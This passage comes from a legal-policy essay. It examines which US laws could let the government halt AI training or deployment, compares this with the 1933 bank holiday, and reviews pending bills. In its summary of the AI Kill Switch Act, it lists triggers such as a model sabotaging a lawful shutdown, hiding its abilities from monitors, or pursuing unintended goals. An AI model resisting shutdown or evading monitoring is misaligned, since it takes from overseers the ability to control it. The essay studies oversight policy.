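The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists three other permanent sections, including section 707, which protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from liability, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that cut off a customer's training run under such an order would be protected immediately, whereas a bank that refused to pay its depositors in 1933 had no such protection until Congress approved the closure.

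A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but narrow section 101, so that the President could use it only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August.

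### Foreign threats under IEEPA

IEEPA gives the President much stronger powers than the Defense Production Act, but he can use them only against a threat that comes mainly from abroad and for which he has declared an emergency. Any transaction he restricts must also involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

A subscription sold to a customer in Toronto easily meets the second condition. The first would also be met if the President feared that foreign spies were using a model to plan cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. IEEPA therefore avoids the argument over whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

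A training run in Ohio is different. If the developer is American, uses its own chips and employs no foreign contractor, the government would have to find a foreign interest elsewhere, perhaps in a loan or an investor's shares. But shareholders do not normally own a company's computers. The threat may also be domestic, since if officials fear that the model itself will behave dangerously, the source of the danger is the American company training it. Their case would be stronger if they feared that a foreign government was about to steal the weights, but they would still have to explain why stopping the training was a response to the theft.

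The Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994, further restricts IEEPA. It forbids the President to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the ban would also have stopped users from sharing videos across borders.

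A model's answers look like information, and its weights arguably do too. The government has two arguments that the amendment does not protect them. The Treasury has long read the amendment to protect only material that already exists when a transaction takes place, and an answer does not exist until the customer asks for it. This argument is weaker for weights, which exist as soon as training ends. Congress also excluded some material that export law already controls for security reasons, and that exclusion might cover model weights if the Commerce Department put them on its control list. No court has ruled on either argument.

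### Export law and training at home

Export law can keep a model's weights away from foreigners, but it gives the government much less control over training inside the United States. The Commerce Department could require a license before foreign researchers worked with unreleased weights. That might seriously delay a laboratory with many foreign staff, but American citizens and permanent residents could keep working.

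The department also restricts how Americans may help others build weapons. A person needs a license to give "support" to certain weapons programs, and the rules define that word broadly, according to the survey. Officials might argue that training a model that can design a biological weapon supports whoever later uses it to design one. But the rules depend on what the person knows about the weapons program, and a developer that trains a general model and tries to block such uses does not obviously know of one.

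Most published software also falls outside the export regulations. If a company has already posted its weights online for anyone to download, the department generally cannot use these rules to make it withdraw them, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

### Closing networks under section 606

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over some communications equipment in an emergency. Roosevelt used an earlier version after Pearl Harbor to let a wartime board close radio stations. Section 606(c) applies in war or any national emergency the President proclaims. It covers radio stations and other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the other devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers might steer by radio signals.

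According to the survey, a court might conceivably apply section 606(c) to data centers running AI systems that can help with navigation, but this is unlikely. The argument is very weak because the section's wording refers to the signal a device emits, not to what its software can do. A server gives off faint radio noise, but no pilot could use it to find a city.

Section 606(d) is more dangerous for an AI company. It lets the President close facilities for wire communication, but only if he proclaims a state of war or a threat of war. He could use it to cut a data center's outside connections, which would leave users unable to reach the models running there. Training could continue inside the building unless the cables between the servers also counted as a communications facility.

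### War, procurement and electricity

If Congress declared war, which it last did in 1942, the President could again use section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. It would give him firm control over foreign dealings, although the Berman Amendment also applies to it. It would also let him stop payments through American banks. A developer that could not pay its electricity supplier or its staff would soon have to stop training, even if the Act gave the President no direct power over the computers.

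The government can also refuse to buy from an AI company. The survey suggested that officials might write safety conditions into federal contracts, but in January 2026 Hegseth instead ordered a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every military AI contract. When Anthropic refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The large cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing power also sell to the Pentagon, so this ban could have nearly stopped Anthropic's work. The government later conceded in court that the ban had no statutory basis.

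On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held one designation unlawful, finding that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The surviving designation keeps Anthropic's models out of Defense Department work but does not stop the company from training them or selling them to anyone else.

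Electricity orders are an even more indirect method. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can direct how power is generated and delivered in an emergency, such as a shortage. He might be able to justify temporarily cutting power to data centers if they threatened to cause blackouts, but not if the grid had plenty of power and he simply objected to what the computers were doing. A separate authority, in section 215A, covers attacks on the grid and would be relevant if an AI system were involved in one. Orders under that section last 15 days at a time.

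### The rest of the 2024 survey

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in several privacy cases it made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. It could try to use this authority to make a company withdraw a harmful consumer model, but only case by case. It has recently moved toward less regulation. In December 2025 it canceled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in line with the Trump administration's AI policy.

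Copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, which might in theory include a model. In 2025, Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books, but it kept its models. The committee that reviews foreign investment can block a foreign stake in an AI company or attach conditions to it, and its legal authority does not expire with the rest of the Defense Production Act. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons laws in the survey could apply to particular information or laboratory work, but none covers training a general-purpose model.

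### The European power

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. American officials have to look for such a power in older laws. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, though companies whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying rules. A company that disobeys the Commission faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not use Article 93 to stop an American company from training new models in the United States.

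The table gives a rough judgment of how far each law supports each kind of halt.

| Law | Withdraw a released model | Bar foreign access | Forbid large training runs | Stop internal use and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: allocations | Arguable | Poor fit | Arguable, if defense needs the chips | Arguable, if defense needs the chips |
| Defense Production Act: priorities | Only by using up capacity | No | Only by using up capacity | Only by using up capacity |
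| Defense Production Act: section 705 | No | No | Reporting only | Reporting only |
| Defense Production Act: section 708 | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree |
| Export Control Reform Act | Only as a side effect | Weights probably, remote use doubtful | Foreign staff only | Foreign staff only |
| IEEPA | Not for American users | Probably, subject to the Berman Amendment | Only with a foreign interest and threat | Only with a foreign interest and threat |
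| Communications Act, section 606 | By cutting connections, in war or threat of war | Same | Very weak | Very weak |
| Trading with the Enemy Act, in declared war | By stopping payments | Yes, subject to the Berman Amendment | By stopping payments | By stopping payments |
| Supply-chain designation | Government work only | No | No | No |
| Electricity orders | Only in a grid emergency | No | Only in a grid emergency | Only in a grid emergency |
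| EU AI Act | In the EU | No | No | No |

### A 90-day ban on large training runs

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 the President forbids, for 90 days, every training run in the United States that uses more than 10²⁷ operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition. Biden's order required companies to report runs above a tenth of that amount. The President says new models are finding flaws in software faster than people can repair them. Companies may keep selling and using the models they already have.

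The president's best legal basis is the allocation power. He would declare that advanced chips are scarce and essential to national defense, and order developers to move some of them from training to repairing software. For those chips, the order would resemble the closure of the gold mines. But a developer with 100,000 chips might need only 20,000 for repairs. The government would have to explain how keeping the other 80,000 out of training helped to meet a shortage if they then sat idle or answered customers' questions. A judge could uphold the order for the 20,000 chips and strike it down for the rest, as a judge in 1933 could have enforced the ban on paying out gold but not the one on domestic checks.

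The allocation power is also due to expire four days after the President signs. If Congress let it lapse, the order would probably have no statutory authority for most of its 90 days.

The President would then face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording from Congress before reading a statute to grant a power of great economic or political significance. The power to stop development of a major new technology nationwide would almost certainly qualify. The closest precedent is *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), in which the Supreme Court refused to let health officials halt evictions across much of the country under a general power to prevent the spread of disease.

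The government could answer that "allocate" is a clear word, that it has been used to support this kind of ban before, and that Congress has kept it in the Act since 1950. This argument is stronger than the one the health officials had. The doctrine is also unpredictable, since only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it in *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff ruling. But the old bans concerned shortages, and the President's real concern here is what the new models could do. The government would be more likely to lose than win if the ban left most of the chips idle.

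Free speech is a smaller obstacle. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because source code can be a form of expression. The survey suggests that weights have a weaker claim, since people cannot read them and they only tell a computer what to do. The 90-day order limits how much computation a company may carry out, not what anyone may publish, so it looks more like a rule about conduct. A ban on releasing already trained weights would raise a more serious free speech problem, and so would an order aimed at one company because of its opinions. The California court found that kind of retaliation in the supply-chain case.

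What due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, requires also depends on whom the order covers. The government does not usually have to hold a hearing for everyone affected by a general rule. If the President named a single company, he would normally have to tell it the unclassified reasons and let it reply before making the ban permanent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before it disappears. It found no such urgency in Anthropic's case, and officials had misunderstood how the company's technology worked, a mistake that a conversation could have corrected. The government would have a much stronger case for acting first if a training run were days from finishing.

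The companies would also ask for compensation, because the Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. They would probably get none for a simple ban. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled against the owners of the closed gold mines, largely because the government had stopped the mining without taking possession of them. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer could save a half-finished model and resume training in March, though it would lose the use of expensive chips in the meantime.

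An order for the government to use the chips itself would have the best basis in the statute, but it would also be the most expensive, because the government would have to pay for them. A ban that left the chips idle would cost the Treasury little but would be harder to defend. The Defense Production Act once let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

Courts could probably rule within the 90 days. After President Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, a district judge ruled against him in 21 days and the Supreme Court in 55. At that pace, the Supreme Court would end the training ban at the end of January.

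The 2026 cases were more mixed. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, and soon obtained a preliminary injunction that blocked the government's actions while the case continued. The final ruling did not come until late August. The appeals court in Washington expedited the case there but left the other designation in force in the meantime. The judges reasoned that the country was in an active military conflict and that the risk was "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge who took the same view of the training ban could leave it in force for all 90 days. But the ban would do much greater harm, and to a whole industry, so the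 developers would have a stronger case for an immediate injunction.

### A short stop or a general halt

Those who think existing powers are enough for a short stop partly expect companies to obey an order at once, as Anthropic did in June. Rozenshtein called the legal authority for that order "plausible". In 2024 the Center for American Progress listed the Defense Production Act and IEEPA among the powers the White House could use to address AI. Officials could combine an export letter to bar foreign access, priority orders to take up some of the chips, and a section 708 agreement for companies willing to pause. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a few weeks of cooperation might be enough.

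That view is persuasive for foreign access and for a single released model. It is much weaker if a company keeps training and goes to court. A company would have more reason to do that if it believed its competitors were still developing AI.

One argument that a general halt needs a new statute is that the existing ones were written for other purposes. Lawfare describes the Defense Production Act's main powers as designed for steel mills and tank factories and an awkward fit for a dispute over AI safeguards. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) argues that Congress should settle the question. An article in War on the Rocks blames the trouble in June on the lack of a trusted process for judging a claimed danger and choosing a proportionate response.

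The stronger legal reason is that none of the American laws allows the government to stop a company from developing a general-purpose model simply because the model may be dangerous. Officials would have to identify a chip shortage, a foreign threat, an export, a war or a failing power grid, and the law covering that situation would have to authorize the halt they wanted. This is possible for a few weeks and for some kinds of halt. A nationwide ban on training or internal research would require either the companies' consent or a new act of Congress.

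## Improvise and seek approval, or legislate in advance

A President who wanted a general AI halt today would have to do roughly what Roosevelt did, relying on a statute that covers part of the order and asking Congress to approve the rest. Congress could instead grant the power in advance. Scholars of emergency government have argued about this choice since the 1940s, and several bills now before Congress would let officials stop a dangerous model.

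### Theories of emergency power

Edward Corwin, a constitutional scholar at Princeton, was pessimistic. In *Total War and the Constitution* (1947), he argued that the powers the federal government had assumed for two world wars and the Depression had become part of how it normally governed. In his view, a constitution that protected rights had turned into a "Constitution of Powers", under which a President could define an emergency himself and then respond to it.

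The history of section 5(b) supports him in part. Roosevelt used a wartime clause for four days, Congress extended it to any declared emergency, and later presidents relied on it into the 1970s. But no President has closed the country's banks again, and Congress took back much of the domestic power in 1977. Section 5(b) came to be used more for foreign sanctions and investment controls, which hardly anyone was thinking about in March 1933. Legislators can set an end date for a power more easily than they can foresee how a later President will use it.

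Corwin's former student Clinton Rossiter thought democracies could not survive a grave crisis without temporarily concentrating power. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he set conditions for doing it safely. Whoever will hold the powers should not decide whether they are needed, the government should arrange at the start for the powers to end, and the changes should not be permanent. Proclamation 2039 fails the first condition, since Roosevelt declared the emergency himself, but meets the second fairly well, because it was due to expire on 9 March. By Rossiter's standards the Emergency Banking Act was worse, because Congress let any future President declare an emergency and set no date for the power to end.

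Oren Gross, a law professor, proposed in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials facing a catastrophe should sometimes break the law, provided they admit it openly. The public can then punish them through the courts or at an election, or approve what they did, for instance through an act of Congress. Gross wanted to keep ordinary law from being stretched to fit each crisis, and he expected the risk of punishment to make officials hesitate.

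Roosevelt did half of this. He acted in public and got a prompt decision from Congress, but he claimed that the 1917 Act authorized everything he ordered. Admitting that it did not would have caused a problem that Gross's theory does not handle well. When President Jefferson bought military supplies without an appropriation in 1807, the sellers cooperated willingly, and he alone took the legal risk. Roosevelt needed about 18,000 banks to refuse their customers. A bank that relied on an order its author had called illegal would have had almost no defense if a depositor sued. An AI company would be in a similar position if the President told it to stop training but conceded that he had no power to compel it.

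Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, doubt that any of these legal arrangements matter much. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that only the executive can act fast enough in a crisis, so Congress and the courts mostly defer to it. In their view, a President is restrained by politics, including the need to persuade the public that he can be trusted.

Posner and Vermeule's account fits Roosevelt well, since no court stopped him and Congress approved his bill within hours. Hoover is a harder case for them, because he had a respectable legal argument for closing the banks and still refused. They could answer that his difficulty was political, because he was a defeated President with two days left. That is a good answer, but his Attorney General wanted Roosevelt's support largely because the legal authority was doubtful. With a clear statute, Hoover could have acted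 alone on 2 March, though he might still have refused because he disliked the idea of a full holiday.

Bruce Ackerman of Yale tried to design a better law in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which he wrote with terrorist attacks in mind. Under his proposal, a President could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then continue them for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. A determined minority could therefore end an emergency that had become routine.

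Roosevelt would have passed the early tests easily, since the Senate approved his bill by 73 votes to 7, or 91 percent. The later tests would have been harder. By September 1933 he would have needed 80 percent, so 20 of the 96 senators could have blocked him, and Republicans held more than a third of the seats. Congress had also gone home in June, so he would have had to call it back. The emergency would probably have ended in 1933 instead of formally lasting until 1978.

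Ackerman's plan suits a danger that fades, as a bank run does. If the danger comes from training ever more capable models, it may be greater after six months than at the start, yet continuing the halt would require more and more votes. Once it required 80 of the Senate's 100 votes, 21 senators could end the halt even if the other 79 thought it had become more necessary.

### Why later approval worked in 1933

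Roosevelt closed the banks publicly, and Congress could compare the closure with the law he cited. Members could tell what they were approving, even if few of them had read the bill.

The four-day term limited the harm if Roosevelt was wrong. It also made him legally dependent on Congress, because the order would lapse if Congress did nothing. Before he signed the proclamation, he had called Congress into session for the last day of the holiday, so seeking its approval was part of his plan.

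The deadline also put pressure on Congress, since members could not safely take another day to read the bill. Because of the haste, senators misjudged how far the bill reached, and Congress permanently changed section 5(b) when approving the closure and granting a few months of extra power would have dealt with the crisis.

Roosevelt had a willing majority in Congress. Democrats controlled both chambers, the public wanted the banks reopened, and even senators who doubted that the order was lawful voted for the bill. Hoover had no such majority, and while he waited for Roosevelt's support, the New York Reserve Bank lost large amounts of gold for another day.

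The banks' compliance mattered as much as anything Congress did. Most banks were already closed or under restrictions, and the order protected them from withdrawals, so few had any reason to challenge it in court before 9 March. If a large New York bank had called the order illegal on Tuesday and announced that it would cash checks, the government would have had to defend its reading of "hoarding" before a judge while members of Congress were still traveling to Washington.

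### How an AI halt would differ

Suppose the President orders every large training run to stop on a Monday and summons Congress for Thursday. Some of this would be easier than in 1933. Developers could resume their training runs afterwards, so a mistaken four-day halt would do relatively little harm. Nothing in the technology prevents the President from publishing the order and giving it an end date, as Roosevelt did.

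Compliance is less certain. Anthropic obeyed the June export order within hours. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not thereby promise to obey a unilateral American order. Banks in 1933 did not lose customers to open competitors because the others were closed too, whereas an American developer that stopped training would worry about Chinese competitors that were still training.

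Officials would also have trouble checking whether companies had stopped AI development. Anyone could see whether a bank was open, but a training run looks much like other work inside a data center. The government would need the companies' records, and perhaps inspectors, from the first day.

It is also unclear whether Congress would approve. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of them to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

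This is weaker evidence than it looks. Congress's record on 3 March 1933 also gave no reason to expect action, yet six days later it passed a major banking law in an afternoon. Public pressure can change what legislators are willing to do, but party control may matter more. Democrats take over Congress in January, so President Trump would have to ask his opponents to approve an order that many of them might support in principle but would not trust him to carry out.

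A visible crisis is the hardest condition to reproduce. In March 1933 every member of Congress knew that the banks at home were closed, and the Reserve Banks could count the gold they had lost each day. Members voted before they knew whether the plan would work, but they could see what would happen if they did nothing. When money and gold came back to the reopened banks, the public could see that the closure had helped.

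If Congress refused to approve the training ban on Thursday, the companies would resume work on Friday and probably nothing noticeable would happen. If it approved the ban and no disaster followed, nobody would know whether the ban had prevented one or there had been no danger, but the lost revenue and delayed products would be easy to measure. A President who was right to impose the ban could therefore fail to get approval, while one who had overreacted could claim that the lack of a disaster proved him right. Secret evidence would make this worse, because most members would have to take the danger on trust.

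Roosevelt could also end the closure by licensing sound banks to reopen. The examinations were rushed, but it was clear what made a bank sound. No comparable test exists for a frontier model, and officials would have to agree on one before they could decide when training should resume. This is a good reason to work on a test beforehand, even for people who would rather leave the power to halt training until a crisis.

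### The bills pending in December 2026

Two of the four main proposals date from 23 July. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor one, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the other, the original FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it went from discussion draft to bill in only seven weeks.

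The July version would have let officials suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. It would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version would keep stronger state laws in force.

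Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had argued for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) and favored placing independent monitors inside the companies. Trahan's and Schiff's bills both rely on independent organizations to test models.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, or how much goes into developing them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, conclude that this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft would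 take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

The table compares each proposal's power to halt AI development with the standing power to close banks. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover in their comparison of the three Commerce Department bills.

| Proposal or law | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Court review | Role of Congress |
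|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company petitions within 60 days | Receives a report |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | — | Sponsors promise due process | — |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Until the regulator approves the model | — | — |
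| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | — | — | — |
| Bank closure, 12 U.S.C. 95 | An emergency period that the President proclaims | President, with exceptions granted by the Treasury | None | No special procedure | None in the section itself |

Rep. Sara Jacobs used the words "serious and immediate danger" to describe the emergency power in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Such a standard would let officials act before anyone was hurt. The MONITOR Act goes further, because a developer would need permission to release even a harmless model.

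### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most detailed emergency procedure available for comparison with 1933. It applies to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, sell access to such systems, and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened outside testing. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

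The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order could require the company to suspend some accounts, cut off all users or shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and, where practicable, tell users about the order. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day, a far more serious threat to a large company than the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act.

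A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

This power would not have covered the main uses of government pressure in 2026. The jailbreak behind Lutnick's June order probably came from structured testing, which the bill excludes, and officials mainly feared misuse by people. The NSA's request about cryptography concerned research that was too successful. The bill also would not allow a 90-day ban on all large training runs, because an order must go to the company where an incident has occurred.

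Even a minor incident can meet the trigger. Under a literal reading, an AI agent pursues an unintended goal whenever it ignores its instructions and starts a different task, even if it does no harm. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so small. But if several companies' models had misbehaved in similar ways, the Secretary could choose which company to investigate first, and the text contains no rule against favoritism.

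The bill has one advantage over any improvised order, which is that it requires companies to build, before an emergency, the means to stop a model, block particular users or accounts, and shut the model down. Officials would also have to consider requiring gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. A bank could close by locking its doors, but a hospital or power company that relied on a model might need a backup before anyone switched the model off.

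### Arguments over standing powers

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want Congress to act "before a crisis forces the question", in the words of a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary agreements had failed to give the public any real insight into what AI companies were doing.

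The main objection is that a President could use such a power against his enemies. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, gives the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but keeps it from the Democrats. A President could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor that his family had invested in. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes these worries hard to dismiss.

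Supporters of a statute can reply that the danger already exists. The doubts about Lutnick's authority gave Anthropic little protection in June, and OpenAI then limited a release without any order. A statute with a stated trigger and a right of appeal would at least give a judge a standard for reviewing the order.

This reply is persuasive only if the statute is narrow. A law letting the President halt any model he considered dangerous would give a retaliatory order much better legal support than Lutnick had, and the companies might lose cases they would win under existing law.

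Secrecy is another concern. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for reviewing models in early August but refused to publish it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The executive branch is therefore already building a system to control AI while Congress debates whether to authorize one. A new statute would not necessarily make that system more open. The AI Kill Switch Act requires notice to users and a report to Congress, but it does not require the Secretary to publish the order or the reasons for it, and shields the companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure.

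A standing power may also tempt officials to act too soon. They can use it without first persuading Congress that there is an emergency, as presidents did with section 5(b) each time the export law lapsed. Limiting the power to incidents that have already happened reduces this risk but prevents officials from stopping a model before it does serious damage. Allowing action on predicted danger lets them act earlier but makes the power easier to abuse, because officials can claim to foresee almost any danger. Bureau of AI asks in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* whether anyone knows what evidence would justify a shutdown and has tested the procedure for carrying it out.

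Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a partial answer in an essay days before the June order. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Outside assessment would make it harder for an official to invent a danger, and the assessors could agree on their tests before any particular company was under suspicion. Amodei has an interest in how Congress writes such a law, since it would govern his company. Still, his concern about arbitrary decisions seems more justified now that the government has blocked his company's own models. His proposal concerns deployment, so it would not by itself let officials stop training or internal research.

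The Center for American Progress would accept a clear but temporary presidential power to restrict models. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the President, and it would apply these safeguards "regardless of the authority used". That condition matters because the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the older laws as they are, so a President who wanted to avoid its trigger could have the Commerce Department send another export letter instead.

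A power for Congress to end the halt by resolution would be weak protection on its own, because the President could veto the resolution and opponents of the halt would then need two thirds of both chambers. An order that expires unless Congress approves it puts the burden on the halt's supporters instead, as the four-day holiday did in 1933. Either chamber could then end the halt by refusing to pass an extension.

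But Congress also lets laws expire by accident or because of unrelated disputes. The Defense Production Act's main powers lapsed for weeks in late 2025, and a halt might end the same way while the danger continued. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote in both chambers before the deadline, with rules that stop leaders from blocking it. Thirty days would give members time to hear the companies and question the assessors. In 1933, members had a single afternoon, which was too short to do the same with the bankers.
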